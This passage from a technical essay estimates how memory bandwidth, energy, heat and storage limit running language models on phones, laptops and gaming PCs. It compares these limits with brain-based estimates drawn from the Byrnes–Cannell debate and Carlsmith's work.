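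According to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, speculative decoding usually makes a model two to three times as fast. On the OnePlus 13, Xin and colleagues got 19.8 tokens per second, or 1.6 times the ordinary speed. Sereno also uses speculative decoding, because it can interrupt a draft without losing finished work, and gives up some speed to keep other apps running smoothly. In their tests, the draft model added 0.86 gigabytes, or 19%, to memory use, which is a lot on a phone that may have less than 4 gigabytes free.

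Data centers also use this method to serve a single user quickly. LMSYS (2026) describes a system with four NVIDIA processors in which the draft model proposes six tokens at a time. The method saves less when the main model is a mixture of experts, because six tokens may need six different sets of experts, and the processor has to read them all.

### What slow writing costs

People read about 240 words a minute, or roughly five tokens per second, so even 12 tokens per second is fast enough for a chat. However, a model that reasons at length before it answers may write tens of thousands of tokens that the user never reads but has to wait for.

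When a model built like Llama 3.1 8B generates 30,000 tokens of reasoning, its cache grows from nothing to 3.9 gigabytes. The phone reads about 6 gigabytes per token on average, so the reasoning takes 37 minutes at the maximum speed its memory bandwidth allows and an hour at 60% of that speed. The minimum time would be 26 minutes on an iPhone 18 Pro, 18 minutes on a laptop with an M6, and 5 minutes on one with an M5 Max.

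Speed also limits which problems a model can solve before a deadline. In one minute, a model can write at most about 8,100 tokens of reasoning on a laptop with an M5 Max and 1,200 on the phone with 80 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The same model may therefore solve a problem in time on the laptop but fail on the phone.

A smaller model can make up some of the difference by writing more. At 4 bits, a model with 1 billion parameters has a ceiling of 160 tokens per second on the phone, eight times that of the larger model. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance reports that Llama 3.2 1B can outperform the 8-billion-parameter version by searching through many possible solutions. This works best when there is a way to check answers, such as a test that a program must pass, but it can't supply facts the small model never learned.

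An hour is too long for live translation, conversation or steering a robot. An assistant running on the phone would need at least 83 minutes to book a trip in 50 steps with 2,000 tokens of reasoning at each, and some prices might change in that time. But many valuable answers, such as a mathematical proof, a repaired program or a review of someone's tax records, are worth about as much the next morning. In eight hours, the phone could finish a dozen answers of 30,000 tokens each, if its battery and cooling allowed.

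The same goes for some of the dangers that led Byrnes to ask about home hardware. Someone who wanted an AI to design a pandemic virus could wait a week for the result, or divide the work among several computers. Low bandwidth would matter more if the AI were competing against faster machines, for example if it were trying to break into a network while other AIs repaired it.

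## Whether energy and heat run out before bandwidth

A phone uses a small amount of energy to move each bit from memory to the processor, and that energy ends up as heat. Extra bandwidth therefore uses extra power, unless engineers also reduce the energy needed for each bit. A phone that writes long answers all night has to keep getting rid of the heat.

### The energy needed to move a bit

To read a bit, a DRAM chip opens a row of memory cells and sends a signal along wires to the processor. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an AI processor, estimates the energy of each step in the stacked memory that data centers use. Opening the row takes 0.18 picojoules per bit, and each millimeter of wire takes another 0.2. A picojoule is a trillionth of the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. The total reported for HBM3e, a recent type of stacked memory, is 3.44 picojoules per bit.

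Other estimates are higher. *LLMET* (2026), a tool for comparing memory designs, uses 5.7 to 6.6 picojoules and assumes that phone memory needs as much as an older type of data-center memory. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) uses a model based on chip measurements and gives 6.2 to 6.7 picojoules for the newer HBM4, depending on its speed. The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. *PIM-AI* (2024), for example, includes the circuits at both ends of the connection between a phone's memory and its processor. None of these figures is a direct measurement of the memory in a 2026 phone. Four picojoules is a reasonable round number, though it may be too low.

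At 4 picojoules per bit, reading 80 gigabytes per second takes

80 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits × 4 × 10^−12 joules = 2.6 watts

At 6.6 picojoules, it takes 4.2 watts. The table gives the power for other devices at 4 picojoules per bit.

| Device | Bandwidth | Power for reading memory |
|---|---|---|
| Typical high-end phone | 80 GB/s | 2.6 W |
| iPhone 18 Pro | 115 GB/s | 3.7 W |
| Laptop with M6 | 170 GB/s | 5.4 W |
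| RTX Spark | 300 GB/s | 9.6 W |
| Laptop with M5 Max | 614 GB/s | 20 W |
| Graphics card in a gaming PC | about 1,000 GB/s | 32 W |

Arithmetic takes much less energy than reading parameters. The Hailo-10H, an AI chip for small devices, can perform 40 trillion operations per second on less than 5 watts, according to *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026). That is at most 0.125 picojoules per operation. Reading a 4-bit parameter takes 16 picojoules, while multiplying by it and adding the result takes two operations, or at most 0.25 picojoules. For each token, a model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 0.13 joules for reading and at most 0.002 joules for arithmetic.

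Real phones can use several times as much energy as reading memory requires. When Tummalapalli and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 4 bits on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra with the screen off, it used about 0.146 joules per token. Reading the parameters should take only 0.024 joules. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *EnerInfer* that memory added little to the temperature of a phone running a language model, and that most of the heat came from the AI circuits. This is probably because these circuits run at their highest clock speed throughout decoding, even though they spend much of that time waiting for data.

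### How much heat a phone can shed

Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained a small add-on to a 3-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro for hours. The phone drew 4.0 to 4.2 watts more than when idle, which they take to be the most its case can dissipate. Training began at 166 tokens per second and settled at 83 to 89, because the system lowered the clock speed to keep the phone from getting hotter. Half of the slowdown came within six minutes.

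Pausing for one second after each training step cooled the phone and made the next step faster, but the phone still completed 8 to 9% fewer steps per hour than it did without pauses. With three-second pauses, it completed over 20% fewer. Generating text uses the arithmetic circuits less heavily than training does, so a phone may take longer to heat up, but the case limits how fast the phone can lose heat during either task.

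This also limits how much bandwidth a phone can use for long. At 4 picojoules per bit, 4.1 watts is enough to read 128 gigabytes per second if the processor uses no power. The iPhone 18 Pro's 115 gigabytes per second is close to that limit. A phone with 400 gigabytes per second would need almost 13 watts for its memory alone, so it could use its full bandwidth only in short bursts.

Engineers can lower the energy per bit by shortening the wires. The memory proposed in *RPU* uses 1.45 picojoules per bit, which would allow about 350 gigabytes per second on 4.1 watts. But each module holds 768 megabytes and costs 1.8 times as much per gigabyte as HBM3e, so a phone maker would have to give up capacity to get more bandwidth.

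Samsung has tried doing some of the arithmetic inside the memory, so that less data has to leave it. Financial News (2026) reports that this raised the speed of Llama 3.1 8B from 27 to 81.3 tokens per second in Samsung's own tests and also lowers power consumption. Reading 4 gigabytes from ordinary memory 81.3 times a second would take about 10 watts. Samsung also plans to release a low-power memory with a wider connection for phones in 2028, according to TweakTown's *Samsung to launch next-gen LPW DRAM for on-device AI in 2028* (2025). If these products work as intended, they will ease both the bandwidth and heat limits.

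### A minute of writing and an hour

A phone usually finishes a short answer before heat matters. At 12.5 tokens per second, the speed of the OnePlus 13 with an 8-billion-parameter model, 500 tokens take 40 seconds. Zou and colleagues found that the back of a phone running at its highest clock speeds can pass 42°C, their limit for comfort, after 100 seconds, and 45°C after 200. Bandwidth and software therefore determine the speed of a short answer, unless the phone is already warm.

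Tummalapalli and colleagues tested sustained use by giving each device the same 258-token prompt 20 times, with a one-second gap between answers. An iPhone 16 Pro reached 40.5 tokens per second at first, averaged 25 from the third answer on, and ended at 23.7. The Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed less, from 12.2 to about 10.4, but the researchers had turned off its screen and made it process prompts in small chunks to keep it cool. In earlier runs with less careful settings, Android eventually forced the graphics processor down to its lowest speed.

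During an hour of continuous work on a phone, heat becomes a limit before bandwidth does. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in this test takes up about 0.75 gigabytes, so a phone that reads 80 gigabytes per second from memory could in principle generate more than 100 tokens per second. The iPhone reached less than a quarter of that speed when hot. It was well short even when cool, which suggests that software or other parts of the chip also held it back. A larger model would come closer to its bandwidth limit, but it would need more energy per token.

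A phone can generate more text before it gets too hot if it runs more slowly. Higher clock speeds need a higher voltage, and power rises with the square of the voltage. In a test by Zou and colleagues that started at 37°C, a phone at its highest clock speeds generated 690 tokens in 40 seconds before reaching 42°C. At a more efficient setting, it generated 1,784 tokens in 165 seconds, or about 11 tokens per second, which is still faster than most people read.

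The battery saving is smaller. On one phone, a 20% cut in speed produced 40% more tokens per joule, counting only the energy used by the AI circuits and memory. In two everyday tasks, the method saved 4 to 11% of the energy used by the whole device, including the screen.

### What an answer costs in battery charge

The iPhone 17 Pro's battery stores 55.6 kilojoules (15.4 watt-hours), and Geyko and colleagues were able to use about 52 kilojoules of a full charge for training. The longest run emptied the battery after 3.6 hours, when it was little more than half finished.

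One charge would power decoding at the same 4.1 watts for about 3.5 hours. At 12.5 tokens per second, that is 0.33 joules per token and about 160,000 tokens per charge. If only reading memory drew power, at 2.6 watts, the charge would last 5.6 hours.

At the maximum speed the phone's bandwidth allows, a 30,000-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model takes 37 minutes. At 4.1 watts, each answer uses about 9 kilojoules, so the battery would run out during the sixth. A dozen answers overnight would use two full charges, so the phone would need to be plugged in. Charging may slow the phone slightly. Geyko and colleagues found that one training run took 5 to 10% less time on battery than plugged in, perhaps because charging produces heat.

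The iPhone 16 Pro lost 5% of its charge while generating 20 answers in about 11 minutes. At that rate, a full battery would last 3.7 hours. This fits the other figures but only weakly confirms them, because apps on the iPhone 17 Pro could read the battery level only in steps of 5%. If the older phone works the same way, the true loss could have been much larger or smaller.

### Measurements on two Android phones

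Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, measured the energy a Galaxy S25 Ultra used to generate short answers. They ran eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on the phone's main processor, using llama.cpp. Each model summarized a text of about 100 tokens in at most 100 tokens. They repeated this 30 times for each of two 4-bit formats and let the phone cool for 200 seconds between runs.

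One summary took about 50 joules with the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B, and more than 300 with the largest, Gemma-2-9B. Fifty-two kilojoules would cover about 1,000 summaries with the small model or 170 with the large one. Ehsani and colleagues describe energy as rising almost exponentially with model size, but the rise between these two models seems slower, since the larger has 18 times as many parameters and used about six times as much energy.

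Only the smallest model used less energy than OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture of experts with about 7 billion parameters in total. Battery drain depends on how many parameters a model uses for each token.

Of the two formats, the one that stored the parameters in fewer bytes used slightly more energy, because the processor had to do extra work to reconstruct each parameter. The tests included long cooling breaks, so the results show how much battery energy occasional questions use, but not how the phone would perform during an hour of questions.

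Moving a language model from a phone's main processor to its AI circuits can drain the battery faster, although in principle it can save energy. *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (Li, Qi and Chen, 2026) reports tests of Llama 3.2 3B, at 4 bits in llama.cpp, on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip and 16 gigabytes of memory. Moving every layer from six threads of the main processor to the AI circuits increased battery drain by 22% with a prompt of about 321 tokens, 32% with 641 tokens and 51% with 1,281.

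The penalty grew with prompt length because prefill was slower on the AI circuits. Across the four models tested, the main multiplication step took 1.27 to 1.62 times as long on the AI circuits as on the main processor. Decoding was only 5 to 20% faster. The AI circuits could not perform one of the attention steps, so the software kept sending that work back to the main processor. Including the time to hand them over, small operations took 8 to 22 times as long as the calculation alone.

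These problems come mostly from the software, which its developers had tuned more thoroughly for the main processor. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI circuits were much faster at prefill. The 51% figure applies to one program on one chip, and better software could remove much of it.

### A laptop or desktop on mains power

A laptop has a fan and can draw far more power than a phone, though its battery can't sustain that for long. Tummalapalli and colleagues also tested a laptop with an NVIDIA RTX 4050 graphics processor. It generated 132 tokens per second with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and used 0.3 joules per token, counting only the graphics processor. Its temperature rose from 55 to 70°C, but it did not slow down.

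The 20 answers used 12% of the battery in less than six minutes. At that rate a full charge would last about 45 minutes, although the researchers estimate two to three hours. Running on battery also limited the graphics processor to about 34 watts, less than half the 75 watts it can use on mains power. The researchers did not repeat the test with the charger connected, so it is unclear how much faster the laptop would have been.

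On mains power, the energy costs very little. At 0.3 joules per token, a million tokens take 300 kilojoules, or 0.08 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the same price, running a computer at 75 watts around the clock would cost 18 cents a day.

### Byrnes and Cannell on energy

Byrnes and Cannell, who disagreed about how much a person has learned, also disagreed about whether energy matters. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Byrnes pointed out that a machine needing 1,000 times as much energy to do the same thinking would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus cooling. That is less than the minimum wage where he lives, so he thought people would barely notice the inefficiency.

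Cannell estimated from the physics of wires that sending a bit over the three centimeters between a graphics processor and its memory takes about 3 picojoules, which is close to the figures for real memory. A network with as much storage as he attributes to the brain, about 10^15 bits, would use 3 kilojoules each time the processor read all of it. Reading it 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids most of this energy use because a synapse both stores its strength and does the calculation. Only the neurons' signals have to travel far, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of them. Cannell therefore expected efficient AI hardware to combine memory and arithmetic as the brain does.

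At Byrnes's electricity price, 300 kilowatts would cost $30 an hour, which people would notice. Cannell's answer for existing hardware was to run about 1,000 copies of the model on 1,000 graphics processors, so that the copies share each reading of the parameters and use about a kilowatt each. That doesn't help someone running a single copy at home. The 300-kilowatt figure depends on the model being as large as the brain's storage capacity. If 100 gigabytes is enough, reading it all 100 times a second would take about 240 watts at 3 picojoules per bit.

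The two disagreed less about cost than this suggests. In a discussion of his own estimates, Cannell agreed that energy would not rule out an AI 100 or even 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. He cared about efficiency mainly because it affects how far hardware can improve. If the brain is near physical limits, chips that match its efficiency will have little room to improve.

On a phone, the price of electricity matters even less, since a full charge costs about a sixth of a cent, but heat is still a limit. A phone can shed 4 watts, a fifth of what the brain uses, so it could keep up with a person only if its hardware and software together were five times as efficient as the brain. If they were instead 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, like Byrnes's machine, the phone would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months, to do one hour of a person's thinking.

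For a plugged-in computer, Byrnes is right. An ordinary American wall socket can't supply 20 kilowatts, but it can run a 500-watt gaming PC, which uses 25 times as much power as the brain, for five cents an hour. Reading the graphics card's memory at full speed takes only about 32 watts of that, and the fans can remove the heat. If a model fits on the card, bandwidth limits how fast it generates text long before electricity or cooling does.

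## Whether a machine needs as much storage as the brain has synapses

The most direct way to match a brain would be to copy it synapse by synapse. This is probably a wasteful way to build an AI, but if the copy worked, its hardware would set an upper limit on what a machine needs.

### Copying the brain synapse by synapse

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much arithmetic such a copy would take. He multiplied the number of synapses, 10^14 to 10^15, by the number of signals that reach an average synapse each second, 0.1 to 1. This gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. The signal rate is low partly because the brain's energy supply is limited. According to one study he cites, neurons averaging 1.8 signals per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

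In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a computer can calculate this with one addition. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations per signal, in case details such as the gradual opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane matter. His estimate comes to 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that a machine needs more than 10^21.

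These estimates cover only arithmetic. Carlsmith warns that a computer would also need enough memory and bandwidth, and that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in brain simulations. Eugene Izhikevich, for example, did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store every synapse in a simulated brain, so the program regenerated the connections at each time step.

Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits are enough to store a synapse's strength, so 100 trillion synapses would take up roughly 100 terabytes. If the computer reads one byte for each synaptic event, it would need a bandwidth of roughly 10 to 1,000 terabytes per second.

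The table compares these needs with a phone and a gaming PC. The phone has 12 gigabytes of memory, reads 80 gigabytes per second and performs 40 trillion operations per second. The gaming PC has an NVIDIA RTX 4090, the graphics card in Byrnes's estimate, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, reads 1,000 gigabytes per second and performs 83 trillion operations per second. Low and high estimates are in parentheses. The low storage estimate is for 100 trillion synapses at one bit each, and the high one is for 300 trillion at one byte each.

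| Resource | Amount needed | Phone falls short by a factor of | Gaming PC falls short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 100 TB (12.5 to 300) | 8,300 (1,000 to 25,000) | 4,200 (520 to 12,500) |
| Bandwidth | 100 TB/s (10 to 1,000) | 1,250 (125 to 12,500) | 100 (10 to 1,000) |
| Arithmetic | 1,000 trillion operations/s (10 to 100,000) | 25 (none to 2,500) | 12 (none to 1,200) |

Storage is the largest shortfall on both devices and the least uncertain. Its high estimate is 24 times its low one, compared with 100 times for bandwidth and 10,000 times for arithmetic. The storage and bandwidth ranges overlap, but more synapses would raise both shortfalls. The copy reads an average synapse at most once a second, while the phone can read its whole memory almost seven times a second, so the phone's storage shortfall is more than six times its bandwidth shortfall, however many synapses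 there are.

This assumes that the program does work for a synapse only when a signal arrives. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With 1,000 steps per second, 100 trillion synapses would need 10^17 updates per second, and bandwidth would become by far the largest shortfall. Carlsmith regards these constant updates as an engineering problem, not something the brain's abilities depend on. The program also has to store where each synapse leads. At Nowinski's five bytes per address, this would multiply the storage and bandwidth needed by about six.

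AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the brain has 18 to 640 trillion synaptic events per second, which is within Carlsmith's range. This agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates multiply the same two quantities, and Carlsmith took his signal rate partly from AI Impacts' work. AI Impacts also suggests that communication may limit the brain more than calculation does, because the brain devotes much of its mass and at least 10% of its energy to carrying signals.

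A 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, described in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, is the closest anyone has come to a full copy of the human brain. It simulated all 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors, but no brain model yet includes every component a working copy would need.

Hardware is not the only obstacle to simulating a brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Biologists have had a map of them since 1986, and any phone could store it. But when Carlsmith wrote his report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations.

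### The case for counting synapses

Cannell accepts 10^14 synaptic events per second as a middle estimate, but objects to comparing it with a graphics card's advertised arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth would determine the speed of a single copy of a brain-sized model, as it does in decoding. At one byte per event, the model would need 10^14 bytes per second, which is the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090 cards. But holding the model would take about 4,200 cards, because 100 cards have only 2.4 terabytes of memory, about a fortieth of the storage needed.

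Cannell agrees that the brain probably contains much less than 100 terabytes of information, but argues that we can infer little from this about how large an efficient brain must be. He thinks circuits that run efficiently never compress information efficiently.

Cannell takes one of his examples from computer graphics. A program can store a three-dimensional scene as a small neural network, but it must then use every parameter to work out the color of a single point. It can also store the scene as a large table and look the point up in a few steps, which takes much more memory but much less computation. Cannell thinks the brain is like the table and an ordinary language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, is like the small network.

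This trade-off favors different choices in a brain and a phone, so a phone doesn't necessarily need a brain-sized model. The brain has very little energy and a great many synapses, so using extra storage to save work makes sense. A phone has little memory, and more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity can be idle during decoding. It can therefore do more arithmetic to save storage, as long as the smaller model doesn't require too much reading from memory.

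Cannell also compares the brain's capacity with a lifetime of experience. He estimates that the senses supply about a million bits per second after compression, or 10^15 bits over a billion seconds (32 years). At 5 bits each, 200 trillion synapses could store the same amount. He thinks this is probably not a coincidence, because a learning machine needs at least enough room to store what it has observed. However, the match depends on a rough guess about compression, since Zheng and Meister put the raw capacity of a single optic nerve at 100 million bits per second. People also forget most of what they see.

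A computer engineer who works on AI hardware made a similar count in a comment on Byrnes's estimate, reaching 68 terabytes for 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection. At 1,000 updates per second, the arithmetic would need about 48 data-center processors, allowing for some inefficiency. Those processors would hold only 3.8 terabytes, so the storage requirement raised the number to 960, at a cost of $24 million. Most neurons send about one signal per second or fewer, so the engineer probably overestimated the arithmetic by a factor of at least 1,000. Correcting this would reduce the arithmetic needed but not the storage.

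Byrnes replied that the engineer also expected people to find better designs than the brain's, and asked why those designs would still need 68 terabytes. The engineer agreed they probably would not need exactly that much, but still thought one gaming card would be too small.

### The case against counting synapses

Byrnes estimated in 2023 that a person has learned only about 10 gigabytes. If he is right, it is puzzling that the brain uses 100 trillion synapses to store it. His main explanation is that the brain stores the same knowledge in many places.

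An image-recognition network can use one set of parameters to detect edges everywhere in a picture. A synapse can only do its calculation where it is, so hundreds of thousands of small patches of visual cortex probably each have to learn to detect edges in their own part of the view. More generally, if 1,000 different calculations use the same piece of knowledge, the brain may need 1,000 synapses for it, while a computer can store it once and read it 1,000 times.

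Duplication by a factor of 1,000 would reduce 59 terabytes to 59 gigabytes. But Byrnes chose that factor as an illustration, and no one has measured the real one. The visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and he says he has no equally good example for most of the rest. He suggested in a later comment that about ten neighboring synapses may have to act together to work as one connection, which would reduce the storage by another factor of ten.

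The engineer objected that a computer working on many parts of an image at once also needs many copies of the parameters. That is true of the small, fast memory inside a processor, but DRAM needs to hold only one copy. Each time the processor reads that copy, it can apply the parameters to many parts of the image.

Byrnes also thinks that most of a person's knowledge is unused at any moment. He imagines someone looking at a painting that resembles a drawing a friend made of them in eighth grade. They don't notice the resemblance until the friend mentions the drawing, and then they see it at once. If the brain searched all of a person's knowledge several times a second, they would have noticed it without the reminder.

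Byrnes thought bandwidth would be enough even without this argument, because an RTX 4090 could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. The table repeats the calculation for other devices and for his later figure of 100 gigabytes.

| Device | Bandwidth | Readings per second of 10 GB | Readings per second of 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical high-end phone | 80 GB/s | 8 | 0.8 |
| iPhone 18 Pro | 115 GB/s | 12 | 1.2 |
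| RTX Spark | 300 GB/s | 30 | 3 |
| Gaming PC with an RTX 4090 | 1,000 GB/s | 100 | 10 |

In practice, the phones could barely hold 10 gigabytes, and only the RTX Spark could hold 100.

Byrnes admits he has no firm argument that 100 readings per second are enough for thinking at human speed. Elsewhere he allows about 0.3 seconds for a thought. In 0.3 seconds, the gaming PC could read 10 gigabytes 30 times, and the phone could read them twice. If the phone held 100 gigabytes, it could read only a quarter of them in that time. A phone would therefore depend much more than a gaming PC on most knowledge being dormant.

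Byrnes used GPT-3 to test Cannell's claim that the brain uses extra storage to save work. If the claim is right, the brain should do much more thinking per operation than a compact language model. Byrnes estimated that the brain's language areas perform 3 trillion operations in 0.3 seconds and that GPT-3 does a similar amount of thinking with 300 billion. Cannell estimated about 300 billion operations for the language areas and 800 billion for GPT-3, and considered the two roughly equal given the uncertainty.

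Cannell's figure for GPT-3 is more accurate. At two operations per parameter, the model needs 350 billion operations to produce a token, and both men also meant to include learning from it. Neither comparison suggests that the brain needs much less arithmetic than the model. But both assume that one token corresponds to about a third of a second of human thought, and there is no good way to check that.

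Chess programs provide simpler evidence. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a program can play chess much better than any person with a "brain" far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes puts such a chess network at under 50 million parameters and a honeybee at about a billion synapses. But a chess program needs to know about only one game, and it makes up for its small size by examining many positions before each move. Christiano thought science probably makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that it was unclear how much better.

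### Spare capacity and learning from little data

Cannell's other argument is that the brain needs a large capacity because it must learn from little data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites a common rule that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter to make the best use of a given amount of computing. By that rule, a network with 100 trillion parameters needs 2,000 trillion tokens. At five words per second, a person would need about 13 million years to hear that much text.

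Someone who heard five words per second without a break for 64 years would hear only 10 billion words, so the brain has about 10,000 synapses for every word. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, also says in O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI* that people have many more parameters than data points. He mentions a theory that neurons send noisy signals to keep the brain from fitting its limited experience too closely.

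Larger AI models learn more from the same data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in which larger models needed fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy.

Kim and colleagues tested how far this goes when data is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They trained every model on several passes through the same 200 million tokens. With standard settings, making models larger eventually made them worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted new text less accurately than one with 600 million, probably because it had fitted its training text too closely.

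The solution was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter toward zero unless the data keeps pushing it away. The best setting for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. With this change, prediction error fell steadily as models grew, roughly following

error = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 300 million parameters has an error of 3.60, one with 1.4 billion has 3.47, and even an infinitely large one would have 3.43. Most of the benefit therefore comes by about seven parameters per token, far fewer than the brain's 10,000 synapses per word. The formula comes from only four sizes of model, so it is a weak guide to anything as large as a brain.

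Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better than training one large model. Kim and colleagues estimated that combining this with larger models and stronger weight decay could match the standard method with about a fifth of the data.

A single model with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate eight models of that size, kept 83% of the improvement from averaging the eight, with an eighth of their total parameters. Most of the extra capacity was useful during learning but unnecessary afterward.

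Byrnes had come to a similar view in 2024. In a correction to his estimate, he wrote that he now understood why a learner needs far more capacity than it ends up using. He suggested that a small part of the cortex's capacity holds the beliefs a person acts on, while the rest tracks a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence gradually builds up for one of them. Once a model has finished learning, a developer could discard those hypotheses and compress what remains into a much smaller model.

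He still estimated a 75% chance that one gaming PC could run AGI. He had already lowered that estimate a little because of Cannell's criticism, before he fully understood it, so the correction mostly clarified the reason for a doubt he had already included. He also guessed that less than 1% of the brain's synaptic events involve updating unlikely hypotheses. For the rest, a machine could use a compressed record of its main beliefs. If memory became a problem, he expected researchers to have many ways around it.

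The 1% figure is a guess, and it helps more with bandwidth than with storage, because a device that rarely reads its unlikely hypotheses still has to store them. Byrnes acknowledged in 2023 that his memory argument might be deeply confused and that AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes. He ranked this third among the most plausible ways his estimate could be far too low. He ranked first the possibility that researchers would miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with much larger machines.

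The results of Kim and colleagues also may not apply to larger models. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) extended the work to 3 billion tokens, but still used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. It found that results also depend on batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Getting the most from limited data can take so many successive adjustments that training becomes impractically slow. According to the paper, a mixture of experts might behave differently.

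### Running a finished model and learning on the device

A device that only runs a finished model doesn't need the capacity that helped the model learn. A company can train a large model in a data center, compress it and send the result to a phone. For such a phone, the number of synapses in the brain matters much less than the amount of learned information.

A device that keeps learning needs more memory than one that only runs a model. The usual training method stores four numbers for each parameter: its current value, the direction in which to adjust it, and two running averages of past adjustments. At four bytes each, these take 16 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte to run a 4-bit model. A 12-gigabyte phone with 4.8 gigabytes to spare can run a model with almost 10 billion parameters but train one with only 300 million. An RTX Spark could run a model with 192 billion parameters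 and train one with 6 billion. Training also needs memory for intermediate results, so the real limits on training are lower.

A device can learn with less memory and computation by training a small add-on and leaving the main model unchanged, as Geyko and colleagues did with a 3-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro. Such an add-on can adapt a model to the device owner's writing or tasks, but it has much less room for new knowledge than the full model.

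This matters for Byrnes's estimate because he considers continuous learning essential for real AGI. If learning took eight times as much storage as the finished knowledge, as in the experiment with eight models, 10 gigabytes of knowledge would require 80 gigabytes, which would fit on an RTX Spark. 100 gigabytes of knowledge would require 800, which is too much for any of the personal machines considered so far. Even 800 gigabytes is far below 59 terabytes. But that experiment compared small language models, and the ratio for a machine that learns as well as a person could be much higher or lower.

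### Models with far fewer connections than the brain

Hinton has argued that AI models store knowledge more efficiently than people. Fortune (2023) reported his estimate that the model behind ChatGPT had 500 billion to a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion. Yet he said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. In a television interview later that year, which Digital Scholarship quotes, he said this suggested that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

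Hinton's comparison relied on an estimate of GPT-4's size, which OpenAI had not published. It is still good evidence that a machine can store a great deal of factual knowledge without 100 trillion parameters. It is weaker evidence that AI models have a better way of learning than people do, because the models are trained on far more language. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, at least 1,000 times as much language as a person could hear in 64 years. A model could therefore learn less from each sentence than a person does and still store more knowledge.

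Kimi K3 allows a better comparison because its size is public. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a thirty-sixth of the number of synapses in the brain, and they take up 1.4 terabytes. It still generally did better than GPT-5.5 in Moonshot AI's tests, so a machine evidently doesn't need 59 terabytes to do many kinds of expert work. But Kimi K3 is 140 times as large as Byrnes's first estimate and 14 times as large as his corrected one, so it doesn't show that a gaming PC is enough.

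Someone who thinks a machine needs as much storage as the brain has synapses could reply that Kimi K3 still lacks some human abilities, and that these might need the other 97% of the connections.

One such ability is learning a language from as little input as a child gets. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on recordings from individual families, notes that children need orders of magnitude less language than large models. It suggests many causes for the difference, including the models' architecture, training methods, and data. Spare capacity may be another cause, but the fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues estimated is much smaller than the difference between a child and a large model.

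Some gaps in a model's grammar come from its training data, not its size. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, scored 78.9% on a test involving words like "himself". Llama 3 70B, with more than 500 times as many parameters and 150,000 times as much training text, scored 49.6%, about what guessing would achieve. This shows that the larger model had enough parameters but probably too few useful examples. It doesn't show that the small model learned as a child does, because the researchers had added a small amount of text aimed at particular grammatical constructions.

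People also keep learning from experience, while the parameters of Llama 3 70B and Kimi K3 normally stay fixed after release. Kimi K3 is 40 times as large as Llama 3 70B, but its size alone does not let it learn permanently from a conversation. For that, developers would have to change how they train and run models, and a phone would also need memory for the learning.

In 2023, Byrnes thought that people's main advantage over AI was working out how to do unfamiliar things. Models have since become much better at this, and the ones whose sizes are public still have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Size may explain some of the improvement, since Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3. But developers have also changed their training methods and let models reason for much longer, so comparing the two models can't show how much each change contributed.

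## What models of phone and laptop size know and can do

A language model's size limits how many facts it can recall more strictly than it limits what it can do. Between 2023 and 2026, developers made models of a given size much better at answering science questions but little or no better at recalling obscure facts. A model that fits on a phone can therefore score fairly close to the largest ones on a reasoning test and still fail to recall when a small museum opened.

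### How much knowledge fits in a parameter

The facts stored in an ordinary model are hard to count because nobody knows exactly how many its training text contained. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing up to 20 million people and giving each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. They used a program to turn these details into short biographies and trained models only on those biographies.

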